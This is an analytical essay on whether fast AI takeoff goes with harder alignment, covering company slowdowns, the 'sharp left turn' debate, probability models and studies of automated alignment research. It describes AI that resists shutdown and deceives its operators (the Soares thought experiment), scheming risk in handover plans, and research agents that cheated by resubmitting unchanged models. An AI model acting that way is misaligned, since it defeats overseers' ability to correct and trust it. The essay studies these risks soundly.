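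Amodei hopes that slowing down could give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he thinks this would greatly reduce the risk if they spent the time on alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time did not act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

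The delays to date have been much shorter. OpenAI's two training pauses, in August and September, add up to less than three weeks, although it held back its largest run for longer. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, or roughly a ninth of a year. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

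A pause can also interrupt safety research. OpenAI's tighter rules in August left many experiments waiting for more secure systems, and the company moved its safety and alignment work to those systems first so that this work could restart sooner. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. These reassignments could matter more than the six weeks because they may last longer.

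A company acting alone can't gain much time, because its pause delays the next level of capability only until its nearest rival gets there. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If it pauses for two months, the world reaches that level two months later than it would have. If it pauses for six months, the delay is only three, because the rival gets there first.

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than 6–12 months. So if one American company stops, it delays the frontier by a few months at most, and if they all stop, by perhaps 6–12 months. This assumes that followers keep going at the same speed when the leader stops. They may slow down if they have been copying the leader, or speed up if they see a chance to win. Still, the estimates suggest that gaining an extra year or two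 would require cooperation from China or a much wider American lead.

Amodei's plan covers all of these levels. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. The third step is coordination with other governments, including China's. He says the steps need not come strictly in order. If the estimate of the leads is right, though, the first two could achieve at best the lower end of what he hopes for.

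He wants to slow progress, not stop it. If critical capability is a year away at the current pace, gaining an extra year means halving the pace for two years. At Anthropic, where METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, this would only restore the speed of a year or so earlier. That makes the proposal sound less radical, but further acceleration could use up the gain. If the pace doubled again, companies would have to cut it to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

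Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. In November OpenAI opened a pilot programme to Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, but Inc. Russia says that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

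A company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace until it has to fall behind a rival. When OpenAI paused in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up. Investors may accept a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced its six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is short, so the rise doesn't show that investors would accept a year.

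According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each country learn faster from the other's failures. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that supports outside auditing, but it is voluntary. So national governments have responded more as Soares expected than the companies have. California's lawsuit is an exception, because Bonta is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

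Even a willing government might be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would be 64 times as long by the time a law that took two years had passed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, contains five proposals for American law. They include mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Another would let the government block the training or release of models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would write the link between difficulty and time into law, since companies that found alignment harder would have to wait longer, but only where the tests could detect the difficulty.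 Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei's optimism rests on the assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most problems with current systems, but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If thezvi is right, a year or two might not be enough, and a company that kept to its safety standards could still be going too fast.

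Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would hurt its competitive position more than the first six weeks did, because its rivals will have had that time to catch up.

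## Why might a fast takeoff go with harder alignment?

Difficulty and time could be linked even if no company ever slowed down, because the same facts about AI might determine both how fast takeoff is and how much research alignment needs. The 2022 exchange that separated intrinsic difficulty from difficulty in practice was mostly about this. According to the original post, alignment might come by default, require methods that people can develop with some effort, or require mathematical proofs that nobody can yet produce. The post called this difficulty orthogonal to takeoff speed, meaning that either could vary without the other. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the faster we expect takeoff to go, the more likely it is that alignment is hard.

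The commenter argued in part that a fast takeoff leaves less time, which reduces the labour available but not the labour needed. The commenter also worried that AI able to do useful alignment research might arrive only after a jump in capability, when dangerous AI would already exist. This too would mainly reduce the labour available.

The commenter's other two reasons concern the problem itself. The first is that if there is a hidden core of general intelligence that AI systems don't yet have, finding it might both cause a jump and break whatever kept earlier systems safe. The second is that people who expect a jump and people who expect alignment to be hard both often argue from human evolution.

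The two writers were partly arguing about different things. By takeoff speed, the post's author meant roughly the time between near-human AI and a jump in capability. On that definition even a slow takeoff ends in a jump, so the jump can't be what makes fast takeoffs worse. The commenter mostly argued that *jumps* go with hard alignment. That argument also links alignment difficulty to calendar time if jumps make takeoff short, as they would if AI went most of the way from human level to superintelligence in one step.

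### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the hidden-core argument is in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some AI will start doing very well in areas far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

In one thought experiment, a company trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. The systems let designated characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training. It still avoids wishful thinking in its new surroundings, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, and it begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

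Soares expects this asymmetry because many different tasks reward the same ways of thinking accurately, so a system under pressure to perform will tend to learn them however it was trained. But accurate thinking is compatible with almost any goal, and no comparable pressure pushes the system's goal towards what people wanted. A capable system also has reasons to stay in operation, which work against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.

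The turn is about AI becoming general enough to be dangerous. An AI could get there by improving itself, but it doesn't have to. Soares points out that humans far outdo other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds.

A sharp left turn lowers *s*, the chance that a fix found on weaker systems works on the first one that could take power, and it may also shorten takeoff. But Soares says he doesn't consider alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He thinks it is a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made trickier because people probably have to master it before they have spent long working with general AI. He is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the hard parts, and in a follow-up he goes through current research proposals to explain why he believes this. So on his view, the alignment work needed for a jump may be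 only moderate in amount, but work on today's systems does little of it.

His argument also claims both that capability will jump and that alignment will fail to keep up, but either could happen without the other. Alignment might be hard in a slow takeoff too, if it lagged behind a gradual rise in capability. A jump makes the problem worse because people don't see the safeguards weaken first. In a gradual version of the story, the company might learn from a system that clumsily tries to resist shutdown and fails.

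### One analogy for two conclusions

Soares uses human evolution to argue that goals don't carry over when ability does. Natural selection shaped apes to leave descendants by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. When their human descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't start eating and having sex in order to reproduce, and they invented condoms. Soares also uses human evolution to argue for a sudden jump in ability. Selection worked continuously, yet humans broke sharply from the trend on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo an animal can carry.

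Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, but humans pass on what they learn, so human knowledge could suddenly start to accumulate. Language models already take in human knowledge on a huge scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect AI to repeat that transition.

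*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more generally that explaining one development in human history is no reason to reject all evidence from evolution. If it were, few historical comparisons would be usable. This objection seems right, but if Pope's explanation holds, the human case is still rather weak evidence for this particular jump.

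The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation leaves something out. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate from early 2025, he says that intellectual progress requires producing and sharing ideas, picking out the good ones, and continuing to build on them. He judged that the AI models then available did not combine all of these to any significant degree. An AI that did could keep discovering things without new data from people, much as mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. It would then have options that its developers never considered, and its motives would have to work for those too.

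That could cause both a rapid rise in capability and a failure of alignment. But Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. His mechanism therefore doesn't depend on a very abrupt transition, and researchers might have time for some trial and error during it, though he expects people to waste that time.

He agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training for a detailed comparison. He prefers to imagine a designer who chose the drives of the first humans 100,000 years ago and then left them alone. She gave them a taste for sugar so that they would eat well. She returns today to find ice cream, soft drinks and weight-loss drugs. AI programmers would likewise choose a system's basic rewards and then be surprised by what it came to want. But they have an advantage over her, because they can watch their creation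 much more closely than she did.

People also disagree about whether evolution failed to achieve its goal. Byrnes summarises arguments by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that humans have not gone extinct, still want children and may one day settle the universe, which would be a success by evolution's standards. Someone who accepts both these arguments and the jump could use the same history to argue for a fast takeoff with fairly easy alignment.

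Expectations of a fast takeoff and hard alignment can be correlated because they rest on the same analogy, even if nothing inside AI systems connects speed with difficulty. Suppose someone expects both mostly because of human evolution, and then decides that natural selection is too different from AI training. They should become less confident of both conclusions. They also had less evidence than it seemed, because one uncertain comparison was supporting both.

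### Could alignment carry over better than ability?

Beren Millidge, another writer Byrnes discusses, argues that alignment will probably generalise further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI learns preferences like that, they already cover things it can't yet do, so they can still apply after a jump in ability.

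Pessimists reply that this assumes the AI has really learned the preference. It might have learned something that resembles obedience only in the situations it has met so far. Millidge's argument makes it plausible that a capable AI will understand what people want, but it is much harder to establish that the AI will care.

Experience with successive models might help settle this. A commenter under *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* expects capabilities to rise fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation and add whatever is missing to the training. The commenter grants that recursive self-improvement could defeat this argument. A reply summarizes the optimism, in terms its writer admits are uncharitable, as the view that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet.

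The evidence since 2022 partly supports the commenter. Models have become far more capable without an obvious break in alignment, and some fixes, such as Anthropic's for blackmail, have held in later models. But Soares had already said that a model's ability to answer moral questions would not reassure him. He admitted that it was inconvenient for his view that most of the advance evidence he expected had already appeared. He might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the idea, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a turn. He couldn't say what those thresholds were, so it's hard to tell how much the last four years should count against his view.

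### A new kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) give the clearest recent example of a view of AI that implies both a fast takeoff and hard alignment. Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design fits in a small genome, and the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets.

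He guesses that training such an AI to human level might take only one gaming graphics card. Once the new approach could do anything that looked impressive, getting to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* implies millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects closing the gap to take between almost no time and two years, and at the short end a single training run might be enough. He thinks AGI itself is probably 5 to 25 years away, so his timeline may be long even though he expects a very fast takeoff.

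The same change would make alignment harder. Byrnes thinks today's models are mostly decent because they learned to imitate human writing, including the kind behavior in it. Brain-like AI would instead learn what to do from rewards. It would notice that queuing politely gets people ice cream, but this would not make it want to be polite. Its desires would depend on a reward function written in code, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes an AI care about people. It would also keep learning while in use, so an AI with good intentions today might lose them after months of new discoveries.

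Byrnes also expects help from AI to come too late. He thinks that by the time these systems could contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them than solving alignment. A developer with a large lead and good secrecy could slow down to run tests, but Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

Even in this picture, alignment might require only a modest amount of research. Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because programmers would choose the AI's innate drives directly, whereas evolution had no such control over what people came to want. He suspects the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But researchers would have to do the work before the new systems seemed relevant, and most people now studying alignment focus on language models.

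The argument is probably weakest at its starting point, Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain useful tools, in the same category as programming software and search engines. By his own estimate, more than 95% of people working on AI safety think these models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic fits his expectation badly. He could correctly reply that faster progress on language models is not the discovery of a different algorithm, but his forecast that they will never do research independently looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

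Even if he is wrong about language models, some of his worries about alignment remain. He says that getting language models to superintelligence would take much more training on success at tasks and leave less influence from human text. Alignment could then become harder along a continuous path, without a new paradigm or an especially fast takeoff. That would weaken the correlation between fast takeoff and hard alignment, because alignment could also be hard in worlds without a jump.

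### A jump by definition

Measuring difficulty on the ten-level scale will produce some correlation with sudden jumps in capability whatever AI is like, because *How difficult is AI Alignment?* assumes a sharp left turn for every level above 7. The description of level 8 includes such a jump, so a world where capability rises smoothly can't be at that level, no matter how many years of theoretical research alignment would take in that world.

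It is as if meteorologists classed a storm as severe only if it arrived without warning, and then reported that severe storms are hard to predict. Their report would be true by definition, so nobody would learn anything about the weather from it.

Levels 9 and 10 have less to do with jumps, even though the scale puts them after one. Deep learning, or any AI, might be impossible to align even if capability rose gradually for twenty years. Testing whether speed and difficulty go together requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't mention speed or continuity. One possible measure is the number of researcher-years alignment would take if researchers could study every system safely for as long as they liked. A jump would then affect the result only if it made the problem itself harder, not if it only made experiments impossible.

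### Fast takeoff with easy alignment

The 2022 post gives two examples to show that the variables can vary independently. In one, progress stays fast until AI does almost all human work, and then deep learning stops improving. After another "AI winter", someone finds a new approach, which could lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff. In the other, rising costs make progress very slow before AGI arrives, after which self-improvement could be almost immediate or continue very slowly.

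Both examples are reasonable counterexamples to the commenter's claim that a short timeline implies a fast takeoff, but they don't concern the difficulty of alignment. Exceptions also don't disprove a correlation. Height and weight are correlated, for example, even though some short people are heavy.

The commenter offered a more relevant exception, in which AI helps enough *before* the jump. In the earlier example, the work takes 2,000 researcher-years, and 400 researchers have only two years to do it. Unaided, they complete only 800 researcher-years. If AI tools make them three times as productive throughout, they complete 2,400 and finish the work, even if superintelligence then arrives overnight. The commenter thought this was possible but said it needs extra assumptions, mainly that the abilities required for good alignment research appear before the jump. The results also have to remain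 valid after it. Current models only partly meet the first condition, because they can do many short research tasks but are still weak at judging arguments.

Pope's view suggests another exception. According to Byrnes's review, Pope allows that takeoff could be fast if AI sought out training data, for example by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists can. That AI would quickly become more capable without discovering a hidden core of intelligence, so there would be no special reason for its safeguards to fail at the same moment.

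### How can fixed facts be correlated?

The commenter conceded that takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment are probably both fixed by logical or physical necessity. Calling them correlated may then seem odd, since there will be only one takeoff and nobody can compare the two quantities across many cases.

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are correlated in your beliefs if learning how fast takeoff will be would change your estimate of how hard alignment is. Beliefs about two unproved mathematical conjectures can be correlated in the same way. Each conjecture is either true or false, but if a proof of one would probably lead to a proof of the other, learning that the first is true should make you more confident in the second.

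A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* reasons about logical facts by imagining a number of possible worlds and, on learning such a fact, replacing them with new ones consistent with it. The participant remarks that Yudkowsky is unusual in having many views about strong regularities that should hold in *all* of these worlds. Most people are less sure about these regularities, and their uncertainty creates the correlation between fast takeoff and harder alignment.

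Suppose you are unsure whether there is a hidden core of intelligence. If there is, you think takeoff has a 90% chance of being fast and alignment has an 80% chance of being hard. If there isn't, the chances are 20% and 40%. Suppose also that once you know whether the core exists, speed tells you nothing more about difficulty. If you give the core a 30% chance, then

$$P(\text{hard} \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 66\%$$

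The same calculation for a slow takeoff gives 42%. Learning that takeoff is fast makes hard alignment more likely only because it makes the core more likely. With other starting beliefs, the figures are:

| Chance that there is a hidden core | Alignment is hard, if takeoff is fast | Alignment is hard, if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 53% | 41% |
| 30% | 66% | 42% |
| 60% | 75% | 46% |
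| 100% | 80% | 80% |

For people who are certain that the core exists, or certain that it doesn't, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty aren't correlated. Someone who is sure it exists expects alignment to be hard even if takeoff is slow, so learning the speed of takeoff wouldn't change their view. The correlation is strongest for people who take the idea seriously but aren't sure of it. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the size of the correlation without either making a mistake in probability.

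The correlation also changes as evidence comes in. If several years of smooth progress lowered the probability you give the core from 30% to 10%, your overall chance that alignment is hard would fall from 52% to 44%, and the gap in that chance between fast and slow takeoffs would shrink by about half. All these percentages are invented, and the table allows for only one common cause. Another cause that made takeoff slower and alignment harder would narrow the gap further, and could reverse it if strong enough.

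## Why might a slow takeoff go with harder alignment?

Takeoff might be slow because AI research is hard, and alignment research might then be hard for the same reason. Suppose a researcher tests a new training method on a small model because training a large one costs too much. If results from small models usually hold for large ones, she can try hundreds of ideas cheaply and keep the best. Otherwise, she has to run expensive experiments or guess. She faces this problem whether she wants the model to write better code or to stop lying. So if small experiments and theory are poor guides to large systems, capabilities will rise slowly and alignment will take more work.

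In September 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, suggested that if extra work brings less and less progress in capability research, the same is probably true of safety research. He was commenting on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), an essay defending the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, mostly agreed. He explained that, on this view, a slower takeoff suggests lower returns to research labour, so alignment would take more labour. By the same reasoning, a faster takeoff suggests easier alignment, which is the reverse of what the hidden-core argument implies.

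### More time, but more work

Suppose a company puts 95% of its research labour into capabilities and 5% into alignment. Let *C* be the capability research that would make its AI dangerous, and *A* the research needed to align that AI. Alignment is ready first if

$$\frac{A}{0.05} < \frac{C}{0.95}, \quad \text{or} \quad A < \frac{C}{19}$$

The total amount of labour cancels out. Greenblatt similarly says that anything that simply increases the supply of research labour should mostly help both sides. The condition also stays the same if *A* and *C* both double.

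| | Time until AI is dangerous | Time alignment takes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | 7 months |
| All research is half as productive | 12 months | 14 months |
| Only capability research is half as productive | 12 months | 7 months |

In the second row, researchers have twice as long as in the first but still miss the deadline. A slow takeoff lets them finish in time only in the third row, where the cause of the slowness does not slow alignment research. In the starting case, they would also finish in time if the company raised alignment's share of the labour from 5% to 6%.

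It matters why takeoff is slow. A law that limited the training of more capable models would slow capability research but not most alignment research. A shortage of chips would slow experiments in both. If ideas stopped carrying over from small models to large ones, alignment researchers could have years more than they expected and be no closer to finishing.

### A simple core would reverse the link

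Greenblatt's main reservation was that intelligence might have a small, simple core that people could find largely from first principles, which he thinks would make alignment harder. If this hidden-core argument is right, Lifland's assumption fails, because theory would work extremely well for capability research but not for alignment.

The two arguments can both be right about different worlds. Take the earlier example, in which a hidden core makes a fast takeoff 90% likely and hard alignment 80% likely, and the chances without a core are 20% and 40%. Suppose the worlds without a core come in two equally common kinds. Where research generalises well, takeoff has a 35% chance of being fast and alignment a 20% chance of being hard. Where it generalises badly, the chances are 5% and 60%. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but the results change:

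| Chance that there is a hidden core | Alignment is hard, if takeoff is fast | Alignment is hard, if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 44% |
| 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 60% | 73% | 49% |

With these invented figures, the two effects roughly cancel for someone who gives the core a 10% chance. A fast takeoff should be bad news about alignment to someone more confident in the core and good news to someone who rules the core out.

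The two sides also mean slightly different things by "hard", and a world could be hard in one sense but not the other. Lifland and Greenblatt mean that alignment takes more labour. On Soares's view, the labour may be moderate, but most of the work on earlier systems turns out to be useless.

### Twenty years of research in half a year

The exchange with Lifland began with a rough model of whether alignment can keep up. Greenblatt had objected to the book, arguing that companies will have huge amounts of AI labour well before superintelligence, so nobody will be using today's methods by then. He imagined a million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, each spending 100 years on alignment. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AI without first pausing or slowing down substantially.

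Greenblatt replied that he had not properly analysed the question, then attempted an analysis. He assumed that a company spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, on top of any safety work that pays for itself commercially, and that it never slows down for long. He divided the problem into two stages. In the first, people have to align an AI good enough to take over all safety work from them. In the second, that AI has to keep its successors aligned while 95% of resources go into making them more capable.

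For the first stage, he supposed that such an AI arrives in late 2030, five years after he was writing. He also supposed that AI speeds up safety research by an average of 2.5 times in the second-to-last year and four times in the last. The five years would then produce about as much research as nine and a half years without AI's help. He put the chance at 40% that the AI would by default be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Safety work might reduce this to 15% if companies chose it well, or 25% if they chose it as he expects them to.

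The AI also needs good judgement and has to do its best work on questions where people can't easily check the answer, and the company has to hand the work over to it. Greenblatt put the chance of this failing at 20% with good choices and 60% with the choices he expected, though he later called the 60% too pessimistic. He put the overall chance of disaster from this stage at about 70% as things were going and 25% in the ideal case. Multiplying his inputs gives 70% and just over 30%, so his 25% is a little low.

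For the second stage, he guessed that people are safe if the new AIs can do 20 *serial* years of work, meaning 20 years of one thing after another, before capabilities get too far ahead. He set the limit at three standard deviations beyond the first AIs that people could hand over to, on a loose scale of ability. He supposed that these AIs think about 40 times as fast as people and that 5% of them amounts to more than 100,000 working in parallel. They would need

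$$\frac{20 \text{ years}}{40} = 0.5 \text{ years}$$

Greenblatt thought there was a 65% chance that capabilities would pass the limit within those six months, which leaves a 35% chance of success.

But the AIs doing the alignment work would also improve during that time. He guessed that AIs one standard deviation better would work three times as fast, and AIs two standard deviations better ten times as fast, even allowing for limited computing power. He concluded that alignment would succeed if capabilities took longer than about 18 days to reach the limit. That seemed much more likely to him, so he raised the chance of success to perhaps 80%.

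The 18-day figure depends on how the speed-up grows. If the AIs spend a third of the period at each of the three speeds, they average 4.7 times the original speed and need 39 days. If their speed rises smoothly to about 30 times the original by the end, they average about nine times and need three weeks, which is close to his 18 days.

With three equal periods, 71% of the work then comes in the last one, from AIs at least two standard deviations beyond the first. Those AIs must already be aligned for anyone to trust their work, so most of the research would arrive after people needed its results. The 39 days are also shorter than the two months that one round of training and testing takes in the earlier examples.

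Habryka noticed that the model used much less labour than Greenblatt's original example, with a tenth as many AIs working for a fifth as long. Greenblatt said he had meant the larger figure as a case where nobody could say people were still using current techniques, and that the smaller one was his best guess at what would remove most of the risk. He said factors of five and ten were within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed with the estimates but found the smaller number much less surprising.

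That margin is wide enough to change the answer. If alignment takes 100 serial years instead of 20, the AIs need about six and a half months at 4.7 times their original speed, and the chance of success, based on Greenblatt's 65%, is back to around a third. In the smooth version, they need about three and a half months, and the chance is probably a little under half.

Greenblatt called his 20-year threshold "one really stupid guess" and described the whole model as oversimplified. He thought reality would be messier and, for the first stage, mostly more hopeful, because people might slow down or follow plans that don't involve handing over so early. Multiplying the probabilities for the two stages anyway gives about a 24% chance of getting through both as things were going, and 60% in the ideal case. Most of the danger in his figures therefore comes before the handover, when people are still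 doing or directing the research.

He also accepted that the model left out Lifland's correlation. The model treats the 20 years as fixed and only the speed of takeoff as uncertain. If takeoff is slow because research yields little, the 20 years might become 40. Lifland expects that including the correlation would make estimates of success more extreme, in whichever direction they already lean.

### Is alignment research harder to check?

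Lifland's argument works only if whatever slows capability research also slows alignment research by a similar amount. Greenblatt doubted that the two are that similar, because capability researchers get much better feedback. They can usually see whether a change made the model better at its tasks. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a more capable AI is scheming has to study a system that may be trying to avoid detection.

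Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought this was too pessimistic. He agreed that capability research has better feedback now, mainly because capability researchers can work with existing systems while alignment researchers are mostly waiting for future ones. But he expected this advantage to be much smaller once AI can take over the research. By then, capability research would also depend on good judgement about things that are hard to check, and it would probably involve tasks that take a very long time, whereas research into what causes scheming might not.

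Shah added that much alignment work does not require a real schemer. Researchers can develop ways for AI to help people supervise other AI, study how models work internally, or practise containing models they have deliberately made malicious. Buck Shlegeris replied in the thread that it is unclear whether such progress will reduce the risk from scheming. If he is right, researchers may get good feedback on this work without learning whether it reduces that risk.

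They also disagreed about how often research goes wrong in one field alone. Greenblatt worried that a society of AI researchers might drift badly off course in alignment while staying productive at capabilities. Shah saw no reason to expect this more than the reverse. Greenblatt replied that the risk matters even if both are equally likely. If safety research alone fails in 10% of worlds and capability research alone fails in another 10%, the first 10% still adds to the chance of takeover. Shah thought 20% was a very high chance of exactly one failing, because he would expect the same causes to affect both.

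Although Shah was arguing for optimism, he is in effect defending the assumption behind Lifland's correlation. The more alike the two kinds of research are, the less reason to fear that alignment will fall behind. But that similarity would also make a slow takeoff less reassuring, because alignment research would more often be struggling too.

### Work that can't be divided

Soares has given another reason to expect different returns, which is that adding researchers may not speed up all of the work. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, making it arrive two years sooner is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the work that speeds it up also completes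 all 900 person-years of parallel work.

He thinks watching how models behave is mostly parallel work, since thousands of people can do it at once, while working out the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares this conceptual work to Einstein's general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that a new generation has to learn the subject before somebody sees past them. If alignment had to go through this three times, a five-year crash programme would fail no matter how many people joined it.

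Greenblatt's model partly allows for this, because it counts serial years and relies on AIs thinking fast as well as on having many of them. At 40 times human speed, Soares's 25 years would take seven and a half months. But only the thinking speeds up. If the work also included ten two-month experiments, each depending on the last, those alone would take 20 months. New generations of AI could arrive far more often than new generations of people, though models trained on the same literature might inherit the same wrong ideas.

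If capability research is mostly parallel and alignment research mostly serial, adding more AI workers shortens takeoff, but alignment takes as long as before. In the third row of the first table, doubling the number of AI researchers would cut the time until AI is dangerous from 12 months to six. If alignment work was serial, it would still take seven months and would finish a month after AI became dangerous. On this view, any slowdown is valuable, even if it comes from poor returns to capability research, because serial work needs time above all.

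Soares is also doubtful about the parallel part. In the 2025 discussion, he said he was sceptical that people could solve alignment by piling up a lot of unintelligent labour. He doubted that finding problems would let people fix them, or that they could tell when the research was on the right track. Greenblatt thinks that a lot of AI labour, directed by people, could probably align AIs that are only slightly better than humans at safety work, which is a more modest goal than solving alignment for every future AI. He does not say this will happen by default.

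### What can people safely hand over?

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith asks how far people could trust alignment research done by AI. His answer depends on how they would check it. Some tasks have a score, so anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it with experiments. For conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument about future systems is sound, people mostly have to rely on their own reasoning, and they often disagree.

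Carlsmith considers much alignment research ordinary science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. AI could then do a huge amount of work on better ways to supervise models and detect scheming, which would make it safer to automate conceptual alignment research. He does not think this removes the time pressure. Even if AI could do research as well as the best people, a company might not give it enough time or computing power to finish, and he has no clever remedy for that.

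Part of Carlsmith's argument supports Lifland's link. If people can't tell good research from bad, they will also struggle to automate capability research and other sciences. That would slow takeoff and give companies strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that conceptual alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything capabilities depend on. He also thinks companies might automate capability research long before the rest of science, and use up the time that alignment needed.

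*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most encouraging evidence so far. It covers ten familiar faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a way to train it out of a small model. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and it failed if it made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

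On all ten faults, the agents' best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This bears directly on the returns argument, because in this case the results of small alignment experiments carried over to bigger systems. But most of the original models had only two to four billion parameters, and the largest AI models are far more than five times that size.

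Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans had one try and could not see how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result still shows how much trial and error can achieve when each round is quick and takes few resources. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

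In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This resembles the plan to have each AI help align the next, although the early model had already received some alignment training and Sonnet was working to raise the model's score on that same audit.

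All of this depended on the agents having a good score to aim at. When they worked on a single benchmark instead of several, their methods did not generalise. They also cheated in 2.4% of attempts. Two thirds of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. According to their summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the danger is greater when people judge the work themselves, because they may mistakenly let an AI's errors through.

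Chen and colleagues themselves say that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as the problems get harder. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment would take days or longer instead of half an hour. *N* would then fall sharply just as the faults became more serious.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on work without a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper, which the original researchers then reviewed.

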